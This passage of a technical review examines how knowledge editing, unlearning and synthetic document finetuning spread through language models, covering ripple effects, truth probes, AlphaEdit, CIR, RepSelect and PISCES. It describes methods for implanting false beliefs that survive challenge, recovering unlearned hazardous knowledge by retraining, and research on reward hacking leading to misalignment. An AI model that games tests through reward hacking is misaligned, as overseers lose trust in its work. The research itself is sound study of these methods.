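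| Audrey Hepburn's place of burial (1,233) | France's head of government (289) | Poland's official language (85) |
| Audrey Hepburn's place of birth (1,222) | France's head of state (273) | Romania's official language (78) |
| Audrey Hepburn's place of death (1,218) | France's head of state, reworded (271) | Poland's head of state (77) |
| Mark Wahlberg's citizenship (1,204) | Spain's head of state (266) | Germany's official language (73) |

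Hardly anything follows from where Audrey Hepburn is buried, and it is hard to think of a question that a model would answer by first retrieving that fact. Yet in GPT-J it is connected to about 11% of the facts in the collection, probably because GPT-J represents film stars in similar ways and the collection contains many facts about them. Eight of GPT-J's 50 most connected facts are about Hepburn. Duplicate facts also add connections. For example, the GPT-2 XL list includes France's head of state twice.

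The paper's longer lists give the number of other facts that each hub "affects", but these are counts of similar activations, not of changes observed after an edit. The counts are also hard to compare between models. The top fact in GPT-J has 14 times as many connections as the top fact in Llama 3, but this doesn't show that an edit to GPT-J affects 14 times as many facts, because activations in GPT-J could simply be closer together in general.

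The countries in the other two lists are more plausible candidates for causal centrality, since a model might use Poland's official language to work out which language a Polish person speaks. But the graph provides no evidence that it does. Poland's language could be connected to Romania's just because both prompts ask about the language of a European country.

A fact can also be central without being entangled. If a model works out the Colosseum's country from Rome's, its answer about the Colosseum depends on the fact about Rome, but its activations at "Colosseum" and "Rome" need not be similar. If they aren't, CLaRE would underestimate how far a successful edit to Rome's country should spread. This wouldn't necessarily hurt CLaRE's results in tests with ROME and similar editing methods, because those edits often fail to change dependent answers.

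### Separate predictors for wanted and unwanted changes

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* tests predictors against wanted and unwanted changes separately. The researchers edited GPT-J with five methods and, for each edit, listed facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same lost their correct answer.

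Before editing, they calculated three scores for each edit, divided the edits into thirds by each score, and compared the results.

Unwanted changes became more common as the cosine similarity of keys in the edited layer increased, but wanted changes were most common at moderate similarity and could become less common when similarity was high. The paper suggests that this decline happens when the facts need different new answers. This makes sense because a single matrix produces nearly the same output for nearly identical keys, so it can't easily give the two facts different objects.

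The link mentioned earlier between wanted changes and parameters that move together is based on gradient similarity, calculated only for the edited layer. This similarity was more weakly associated with unwanted changes, which matches the pattern Qin and colleagues found.

The best predictor of unwanted changes was the density of the facts that should stay the same. If these facts have keys *k*₁ to *k_N* with mean *k̄*, the density is

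$$\lambda=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert^2\right)^{-1}.$$

Halving every distance from the mean quadruples the density. The formula doesn't include the edited fact, so a group of facts could be dense but far from the edit. Density may also partly reflect another property, such as closeness to the edit. Facts about one person have similar keys, and if the edit concerns the same person, they will also be close to it. The comparison is between averages for thirds of the edits, so it doesn't show how accurately these scores would predict the outcome of a particular edit.

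### Predicting the damage from unlearning

Similarity also predicts unlearning damage, and linear regression shows why. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) consider a model whose prediction is the inner product of its weights and the input. When gradient ascent makes the model forget an example with input *x_f*, its prediction for another input *x_q* changes by some multiple of *x_q*·*x_f*, as in the single linear layer described earlier. They prove that the expected extra squared error on a retained example with input *x_q* is proportional to (*x_q*·*x_f*)², apart from a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Ignoring that term, if all inputs have length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one has nine times as much expected extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

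Because of the square, a similarity of −0.35 is as harmful as one of +0.35, but CLaRE would rank the negative pair below a pair with no similarity. This could matter in practice, since *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* found a distinct cluster of pairs in GPT-2 XL with similarities near −0.35. But language models are not linear, so it would take experiments to show whether such pairs are more vulnerable.

Dolgova and Stich define the extra error relative to a model retrained without the forgotten data. This comparison is useful because some losses are a legitimate result of deletion. For example, a model that had never seen which country Rome is in might also be less certain about the Colosseum. In one experiment, they made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9. The digits whose representations were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy compared with the retrained model. Retraining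 a large language model for every such comparison would usually cost too much.

Researchers have observed the same pattern in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that collateral damage is concentrated near the forget set. *GONE* (2026) compared retained facts by their average similarity to the forgotten ones. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by about 10 percentage points between the most and least similar quarters. Some of that gap may have existed before unlearning, because the comparison doesn't measure the change in probability.

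Gradients can also indicate whether some damage is unavoidable. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a threshold of difficulty above which no unlearning step can achieve the required forgetting without increasing the loss on the retain set. A stricter forgetting requirement makes it harder to avoid that increase.

The forget set and the retain set each have a loss gradient. To a first approximation, a step at right angles to the retain gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged. If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.95, only 31% of the forget gradient's length is at right angles to the retain gradient, so a step restricted to that direction must be about 3.2 times as long as an unrestricted one to increase the forget loss by the same amount. Longer steps make the approximation less reliable, so damage may occur even when the calculation predicts none. The calculation also treats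 the retain set as a whole, so it can't show which facts the step will damage.

### What activations can show about causal influence

Predicting causal centrality is harder than predicting damage, because the activations at one layer don't determine how later layers use them. Suppose two models have identical weights up to some layer, and both produce the activation (1, 1) there when asked which country the Colosseum is in. The first number represents Rome's country, and the second represents a memorised fact about the Colosseum. Model A outputs the first number and model B outputs the second, with a positive output meaning "Italy" and a negative one "France".

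Both models answer "Italy". If an experimenter changes the first number to −1, only model A switches to "France". The two models' activations up to this layer are the same for every prompt, so no score calculated from them could reveal that Rome's country is more central in model A. Activations might still predict centrality on average if trained models tend to use the information they represent, but that would need testing against interventions.

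*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of this limit. Following Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three kinds of claim. Observations support claims about association, such as that a probe can read Rome's country from an activation. Interventions support claims about the average effect, over a set of prompts, of changing that activation. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on one prompt, and require further assumptions about what stays fixed. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't justify a stronger kind. For instance, a probe might be able to read Rome's country from an activation even though the model never uses that information.

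In this scheme, *C(f)* is an interventional quantity, while CLaRE and GradSim measure association. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on models' internal workings and judged that the wording of about half could imply more than the evidence supported. Saying that one fact "affects" others because their activations are similar is an example of such wording.

An experimenter who intervenes on a fact also needs to know which part of the activation carries it. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine it. The features of a sparse autoencoder are generally not identifiable, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. One set might have separate features for Rome's country and its language, while another combines them into one. Overwriting the combined feature would change both facts,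 so the effect on other answers wouldn't measure the centrality of either.

Joshi and colleagues argue that steering a model may require only identifying a group of directions that together contain the concept, whereas knowledge editing requires identifying each concept separately. This is possible if the concepts vary separately in the data. The paper describes a type of autoencoder, trained on pairs of examples that differ in a few concepts, that provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Similarly, it couldn't separate a city's country from its language if every pair were like Rome and Paris, which differ in both. Pairs like Geneva and Lyon, which differ in country but not in main language, would help.

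The shape of a neuron's activity is an even weaker guide to its influence. Searching for sharp activation peaks would be a poor way to find the neurons that strongly affect an answer, even if those neurons tend to have sharper peaks than others. Suppose 100 of Gemma 2 2B's roughly 240,000 feed-forward neurons matter for an answer, and half of these have sharp peaks, compared with 5% of the rest. The search would then find 50 neurons that matter and about 12,000 that don't.

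Adding gradients is more promising, because a gradient reflects how the later layers use an activation. In the two-model example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is (1, 0) for model A and (0, 1) for model B, which distinguishes them. Attribution patching uses this information, but it would estimate only how much other answers depend on a fact, not whether a weight edit will change the representation those answers use. A related question, which Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem, is whether causal theory can predict, before an edit, which prompts the edit should carry over to.

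## Do facts taught through documents spread further than direct weight edits?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) teaches a model a new fact by training it on thousands of generated texts that treat the fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared SDF with AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, and found that models used facts learned from documents much more readily in related tasks. However, the documents also state many consequences of the fact, so a model may have memorised some of these instead of deriving them.

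### Documents from a false world

Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false fact is true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict this text, much as in its original training.

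Training on documents could teach a model consequences of a fact that a single edit doesn't, because the documents mention the fact in many settings. A ROME edit depends on one kind of input, while training on recipes, equipment manuals and news stories has to make the new temperature available from many kinds. Training may also make it available in several layers, which would help when the model needs the fact for the second step of a question.

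The description can also specify consequences that an edit leaves open, such as whether the Earth's year would stay the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

But a document can also state a consequence outright, for example that hotter ovens wear out sooner. A model can then memorise the consequence instead of inferring it from the baking temperature, as Iofinova and Alistarh's models probably did with where people live.

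The change to each weight matrix can be very simple. Slocum and colleagues normally limited the change to rank 64. When they limited it to rank 1, as in a ROME edit, the model's belief in the facts was much weaker after one pass through the documents but strong after ten. But this kind of training usually changes many matrices, while ROME changes one.

### From oven temperatures to maintenance budgets

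The team implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from recent events to claims that contradict basic science. They tested whether the model used each fact in three settings, illustrated here with the cake example:

- practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- direct consequences, such as safety rules for heat in commercial kitchens;
- rough numerical (Fermi) estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

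Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues excluded ambiguous responses. Besides SDF and AlphaEdit, they tested the most convincing of 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). SDF and the prompt led the model to use the false facts in all three settings. The main exception was the most implausible facts in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact but not the rest. The paper plots the rates for each method without listing them, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

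The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it needs a short subject and a short object. The team had to break each description into single-sentence claims, and claims such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%" don't fit that format well. If a sentence puts a lot of context before the subject, the activation at the subject's last token also represents that context. Trying more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. The results therefore show that documents are better for teaching complicated claims, but the advantage could be smaller for simple triples like those in RippleEdits.

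A second experiment is more informative about why documents work, because it changed only the text. It kept the corpus at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. More diverse documents made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions about the fact, but they greatly improved its use of the fact elsewhere.

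Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact with its existing knowledge. But more diverse documents also state more of the fact's consequences, and memorising these would improve the same scores. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing every mention of oven lifetimes from the documents and then asking the model about maintenance budgets.

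### Consequences that no document stated

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide some evidence that models can derive such consequences. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put each document's fact before it in a special field of the prompt. They then put a new fact in that field. The model had seen no documents about this fact, so it could not have memorised its consequences.

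On simple questions, the original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 9% of responses. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A response didn't count if the model mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the model used the new fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about that particular fact, except for facts about events after its original training data ended. These results call for caution because the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Belief was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

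The model could also write out its reasoning before answering, which had helped other models with MQuAKE questions, and Fermi estimates normally involve written steps. These tests therefore show that a fact can spread through written reasoning, but they don't directly estimate *C(f)* because they don't show that the model connects the facts internally.

### Beliefs under challenge

A model might use a false fact but still retain the original one. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find errors in text based on the false fact, and had a second language model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

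Under this pressure, models often rejected facts taught by prompt, although these had spread about as widely as facts taught through documents. They mostly kept the facts taught through documents, except for some of the least plausible. For example, one model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text about it.

More time to reason made little difference. The team implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, then told it to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of the four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The team notes that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned.

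### What a truth probe measures

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents an implanted fact as true. A truth probe predicts from an activation whether a statement is true. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a particularly simple one:

$$\hat y=\sigma(w^{\top}a),\qquad w=\mu_T-\mu_F$$

Here *a* is the activation for a statement, and *μ_T* and *μ_F* are the average activations for known true and false statements. The function *σ* converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the post treats as the model's degree of belief.

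The probe can pick up anything that tends to accompany truth. Suppose the first number in an activation represents truth and the second represents how ordinary a statement sounds. If true statements average (1, 0.5) and false ones average (−1, −0.5), then *w* is (2, 1). A false but ordinary-sounding statement with activation (−0.5, 2) scores 1, which *σ* turns into 0.73. The probe would classify it as true even though the first number correctly marks it as false.

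Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted facts. For both SDF and prompting, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. But models often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is firm.

In a stricter test, they then implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 others they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The table shows how the result depended on the kind of false fact.

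| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe tell it from a true one? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | no |
| Event before the training data ends | In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | yes |
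| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | yes |

A model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the one probe the team examined in detail relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed. Training on implanted true facts as well should have stopped the probes from simply detecting synthetic text, but they may still have relied on how normal a statement seemed.

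A truth probe, like other probes, can't show whether a model's other answers depend on the fact. The LessWrong post cites earlier experiments in which moving activations along a probe's direction changed whether a model judged statements true. But a model could still estimate a bakery's budget without using that direction.

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while a model answered. In an SDF model, these words barely appeared when the model used the false fact it had learned, but they did appear for other false facts. This suggests that the training changed how the model treated that fact without making it accept falsehoods in general.

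### Does the spread shrink in larger models?

The LessWrong post used its probe to measure how three false claims spread in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The claims were wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. For each claim, the post used 20 downstream statements, 20 statements that deny the downstream ones, and 20 unrelated control statements. A downstream statement, such as "School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences", should become more likely if the claim is true. One control statement compared how long sloths and dolphins can hold their breath.

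The table gives the average change in the probe's reading after training. The last column is the change for downstream statements minus the change for negated ones, which cancels any shift that affects both equally.

| False claim and model | Claim before training | Change in claim | Downstream | Negated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| Cakes, 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
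| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 | 0.42 |

In the 3B model, downstream beliefs rose for all three claims, but the control statements shifted too. In the 8B model, the control statements shifted less, and downstream beliefs rose clearly only for mathematics. The post concludes that changes are more specific to the target in the larger model.

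The evidence for weaker spread in the 8B model comes mostly from the cake claim. The dwarf planet claim is uninformative because the probe already rated the discovery as very likely before training, so there was little room for change. For the mathematics claim, the difference between downstream and negated statements was larger in the 8B model, but the claim itself also moved much further, so the spread was smaller relative to that movement.

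The readings for the dwarf planet are also a reason not to treat the probe's output as a probability. The probe gives 94% for an invented discovery that the model has never encountered, so it may be responding to how plausible the claim sounds. In the same model, the average readings for the downstream statements and their negations add up to 1.20, whereas probabilities should add up to 1.

Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that belief in the implanted facts was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. They measured belief with questions about the facts themselves, so their results don't show whether the consequences of those facts spread further in larger models.

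### Unwanted changes from document training

Training on documents can also affect knowledge unrelated to the fact. In the LessWrong study, the gap between the 8B model's average readings for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false documents. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, and the post cites this as evidence that falsehoods caused the loss. But training on mathematics problems, which are not false, also reduced the gap, to 0.75. Documents in the same style about true facts would have been a better control.

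Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at answering whether things were real or fictional, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability. The documents may be the cause, since SDF texts often cite invented experts and institutions. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

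SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted topic where it doesn't belong. After training on documents about the approval of a drug for motor neurone disease, a model might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. When Slocum and colleagues trained on the synthetic documents alone, the model's activations on unrelated web pages also carried traces of the topic. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each document with a fixed marker reduced the unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them.

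### Central facts or implausible claims?

The claims that were hardest to implant contradict basic knowledge, and some of that knowledge seems central, such as the law of gravity, on which much of physics depends. But Slocum and colleagues grouped their claims by plausibility and didn't measure how much other knowledge depends on the facts those claims replace. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted how successfully a claim was implanted, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Centrality might explain some of the remaining variation, but so might many other factors.

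The LessWrong results don't suggest a simple link with centrality either. Much more would change if mathematics depended on location than if bakers used a different recipe, yet after training, the 8B model's reading was 0.94 for the mathematics claim and 0.47 for the cake claim. The mathematics claim had twice as many documents and a higher starting value, so the difference doesn't show that central facts are easier to change.

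The post also reports that related statements with readings near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, and concludes that confident beliefs don't resist change. Part of this could come from the scale, since a downstream statement that starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. Readings that are extreme partly by chance also tend to be closer to the middle when measured again. If noise made up half the variation in the first readings and were replaced by fresh noise of the same size after training, the correlation between starting value and change would be −0.5 even if no belief had changed. The post reports rank correlations of −0.67 for downstream statements and −0.39 for negated ones. The control statements showed no such trend, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. The results also cover only related statements, not the facts that the training was meant to overturn.

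A false claim with many logical implications might also be easier to correct. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse-cube law still retains many facts that conflict with it, such as the stable orbits of the planets. If asked to find errors, the model could use those facts as evidence. The inverse-square law would then be easier to recover because much of physics agrees with it, whether or not the model normally uses that law to compute other answers.

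Researchers could separate centrality from implausibility by comparing false claims to which the model assigns equally low probability. "Canberra is in Queensland" and "the Sydney Opera House has a blue roof" might both qualify, but only the first should affect answers about which state's laws apply in Canberra. If the first claim proved harder to implant with the same number of documents, and interventions confirmed that the answers about laws depend on Canberra's location, that would be better evidence that central facts are harder to change.

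### Effects on tasks and later training

Training on documents does not always affect practical tasks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers to direct questions about these topics, but not answers to loosely related questions or behaviour in downstream tasks. Training on political conversations did affect a downstream task. The results may differ from those of Slocum and colleagues because of what the documents taught. A model can use a baking temperature directly when writing code for an oven, whereas a more critical view of the gig economy rarely determines what a model should do.

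Some of the evidence from larger commercial models concerns behaviour rather than facts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training on documents consistent with its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave, helped reduce misaligned behaviour in tests unlike the training data. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

A belief can also appear well established and still fail to shape what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without doing the task properly. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, but telling them during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment. They tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents. The model then described reward hacking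 favourably, including in related tasks and when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

When documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to reward hack did express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones, such as the one between reward hacking and misalignment. They suggest the documents may even have strengthened that association. This resembles the difficulty with egregiously false facts, but here the model passed the usual tests of belief and the problem appeared only after further training.

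## Can the unwanted spread be reduced?

Developers can reduce the damage that editing and unlearning do to other knowledge, but the methods they use may also block wanted changes. For example, protecting a model's stored answer about the Colosseum's country from an update also prevents the update from correcting that answer. Most evaluations of these methods measure damage but do little to test whether the changes that should follow from an update occur.

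### Training a model with less entanglement

Until recently, most evidence that entanglement causes damage was indirect. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that unlearning was harder when a model's representations of the forget and retain sets overlapped more, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. But forget sets that differ in overlap may also differ in other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

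They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which makes a model store one subject mainly in a small, reserved part of its weights. The subject was biology, and the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The method has three rules:

- On biology articles, the whole model makes predictions, but only the reserved weights learn.
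- On a random 10% of other articles, the reserved part is off and only the remaining weights learn.
- On all other articles, the whole model trains normally.

The second rule teaches the model to work without the reserved part on other subjects. Across the six models, these rules applied to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The method was originally designed for deleting the reserved part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it and applied ordinary unlearning methods to the whole model.

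To measure the separation, they averaged each passage's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects. One of their three measures compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups. By all three measures, the separation was greater in models with more masking, and it increased most between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, with articles on all remaining subjects, because the masking treated these two groups alike. The control groups also moved apart, but three to four times less.

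They then unlearned biology with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularization. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model against the biology text, giving the most weight to the words it predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retained text while moving the weights as far as possible from their original values. They compared the damage to other subjects once each method had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, meaning the probability of a typical word in a biology article had fallen by about a third.

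With gradient ascent and RMU, the models with at least 60% masking suffered about a quarter of the damage that the unmasked model did. However, RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. With weight divergence, the damage was only 1.3 times lower, and the error bars overlapped. None of the methods tried to protect medicine, chemistry and the other neighbouring subjects, but with gradient ascent the damage to these subjects also fell about fourfold. With RMU, the models showed no clear order on these subjects.

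This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's internal structure affects how far unlearning spreads. But masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which might be easier to disable even if the representations still overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. A useful control would be a model that stores biology knowledge in equally few weights but represents it much as the unmasked model does.

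The six models also started with different losses on biology, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that each lost the same share of what it knew. Only one model was trained at each level of masking, and the five runs repeated only the unlearning. The models are small, and the result might not hold for other subjects. The experiment counts any decline outside biology as damage, although a medical answer that depends on the forgotten biology should presumably get worse.

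### Keeping an edit away from stored keys

Selective gradient masking has to happen during training, so it can't help with existing models. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the edit. Like ROME and MEMIT, it treats a feed-forward matrix *W* as a store of keys and values. The columns of *K*₀ are the keys of facts to preserve, taken from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. A change Δ to *W* leaves the outputs for all these keys the same if Δ*K*₀ = 0.

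To find changes with this property, they compute the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues of at most 0.01. These are the directions that the stored keys hardly use. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix *Û*, the projection is

$$P=\hat U\hat U^{\top},\qquad (W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0+\Delta PK_0\approx WK_0.$$

AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ*P* that best produces the new answers, with a penalty on large changes. For a single edit with key *k*\* and new value *v*\*, its solution changes the output for any other key *k* by

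$$(v^{*}-Wk^{*})\;\frac{k^{*\top}Pk}{1+k^{*\top}Pk^{*}}.$$

This resembles ROME's spread factor, with *P* in place of *C*⁻¹. ROME uses directions that many stored keys share less, whereas AlphaEdit doesn't use them at all. The penalty adds the 1 in the denominator, so even the edited subject receives slightly less than the full correction.

The earlier example with two-number keys shows how this protection can weaken an edit. Suppose an edit to (0.8, 0.6) must leave (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. The only direction left is (0.8, −0.6). The edited key has only a small component in that direction, so it receives just 7% of the correction. A third key, (1, 0), has a larger component there and receives almost three times as much as the edited one. Real keys leave much more room for edits, but an edit could still be weak if its subject's key lies mostly in protected directions.

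Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the unedited model preferred the right answer in 89.5% of cases. This fell to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit did better on both measures, but it still did considerable damage to the facts most at risk. AlphaEdit's projection protects only the directions that the sampled keys use, and a similar subject's key may lie partly outside them. AlphaEdit preserved the model's scores on six general language tasks even after 3,000 edits.

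Whether the projection blocks a wanted change probably depends on how the model reaches the answer. If the model works out the Colosseum's country by first retrieving Rome's, protecting the key for "Colosseum" doesn't prevent the answer from changing, because the edit still applies to Rome. If the model has memorised the Colosseum's country under a protected key, the edit can't correct it. The projection therefore probably blocks changes that spread through shared weights, wanted or not, but not changes that spread because the model works out one fact from another.

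AlphaEdit scored about the same as MEMIT on MQuAKE and RippleEdits in the EchoEdit comparison, which suggests that its projection did little harm to wanted consequences. But MEMIT produced very few of them, so the projection had little to block.

### Removing shared directions from an unlearning update

Sometimes most of an unlearning update affects general features of the text instead of the fact to be forgotten. For example, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares the weight update that would make a small Llama model forget "The capital of France is Paris" with the updates for other sentences. The cosine similarity was 84% for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" but only 54% for the original fact in German and 16% in Russian. For less related facts, such as what salt contains, it was about 10%.

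They describe the first figure as Madrid being unlearned 84% as strongly as Paris. But that figure compares two updates, much as GradSim does, so it predicts the effect of a small step and doesn't measure what the model forgot. It does suggest that an update can spread more to a different fact with the same wording than to the same fact in another language.

In a feed-forward matrix, the update from one token is an error signal multiplied by a key. CIR removes the parts that many texts have in common from both before multiplying them. Let *μ* be the average key, scaled to length 1, and let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be the principal components, the directions in which the keys vary most. The method replaces each key *k* with

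$$k'=k-(k\cdot\mu)\,\mu,\qquad k_{\text{pure}}=k'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(k'\cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

CIR does the same to the error signals, using 36 components. Suppose France's key is (3, 1, 0) and Spain's is (3, 0, 1), where the first number represents "capital of a country". Their inner product is 9, compared with 10 for France's key with itself, so an ordinary step changes the output for Spain 90% as much as the output for France. Once CIR has removed the first number, the update uses (0, 1, 0) and no longer changes the output for Spain. It also changes the output for France only a tenth as much as before, so CIR needs larger steps or more of them.

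Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and tried to restore the forgotten knowledge by retraining the model on other facts from the same field. Forgetting tended to survive this retraining only if it occurred before the model's loss on retained text rose by 0.1%. Their explanation is that more disruptive unlearning damages general concepts, which retraining on almost any related text can repair.

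*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined this explanation more closely and refined the method. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 directions most prominent in the hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless text. Those directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while less prominent ones responded to specific laboratory details. Of the weight change within the analysed directions, existing unlearning methods and retraining put 33–41% into the top 50, compared with about 6% for RepSelect, which scales down the prominent directions instead of removing them.

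They compared RepSelect with five existing methods on three models and five datasets, and stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by the same small amount. After retraining, the drop in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best alternative. These multiples are large partly because the other methods did so little within that limit. The probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the hazardous biology answers was 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after retraining. For responses that encouraged animal abuse, the reduction that remained after retraining was only about 13%. Guo and colleagues had also made forgetting harder to reverse, by choosing which layers to train.

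A direction that many texts share is sometimes relevant to what should be forgotten. If every text in the forget set is about one virus, the direction that represents the virus may be among the shared ones, and CIR could then remove it from the update. Sondej and Yang acknowledge a similar problem with tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may be common across ordinary texts. Sondej and colleagues now recommend finding the shared directions in the retained text and dividing each by its variance there. This should help, and *C*⁻¹ does essentially the same thing in ROME.

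Features that many answers depend on are also likely to appear in many texts, so these methods may limit the spread by leaving the most causally central features alone. This preserves general biology knowledge, but a user might still work out the removed answers from what remains. The main experiments in both papers test whether the model still gives those answers and whether retraining brings them back, but not whether the answers follow from what it still knows.

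### Removing a concept's features from the weights

PISCES, by Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, removes a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, without training the model on a forget set. It uses a sparse autoencoder and works in four steps:

1. For each feature, it lists the words that the feature makes most and least likely. An automatic search, followed by a manual check, selects the features whose words match the concept.
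2. It rewrites each feed-forward neuron's output weights as a combination of features.
3. It picks out the neurons in which a selected feature is strong and replaces that feature's value with a negative number.
4. It converts the result back into ordinary weights.

For example, a neuron's output might be 2 × "Harry Potter" + 3 × "owl". PISCES could change this to −2 × "Harry Potter" + 3 × "owl", so that the neuron still promotes owls but suppresses Harry Potter.

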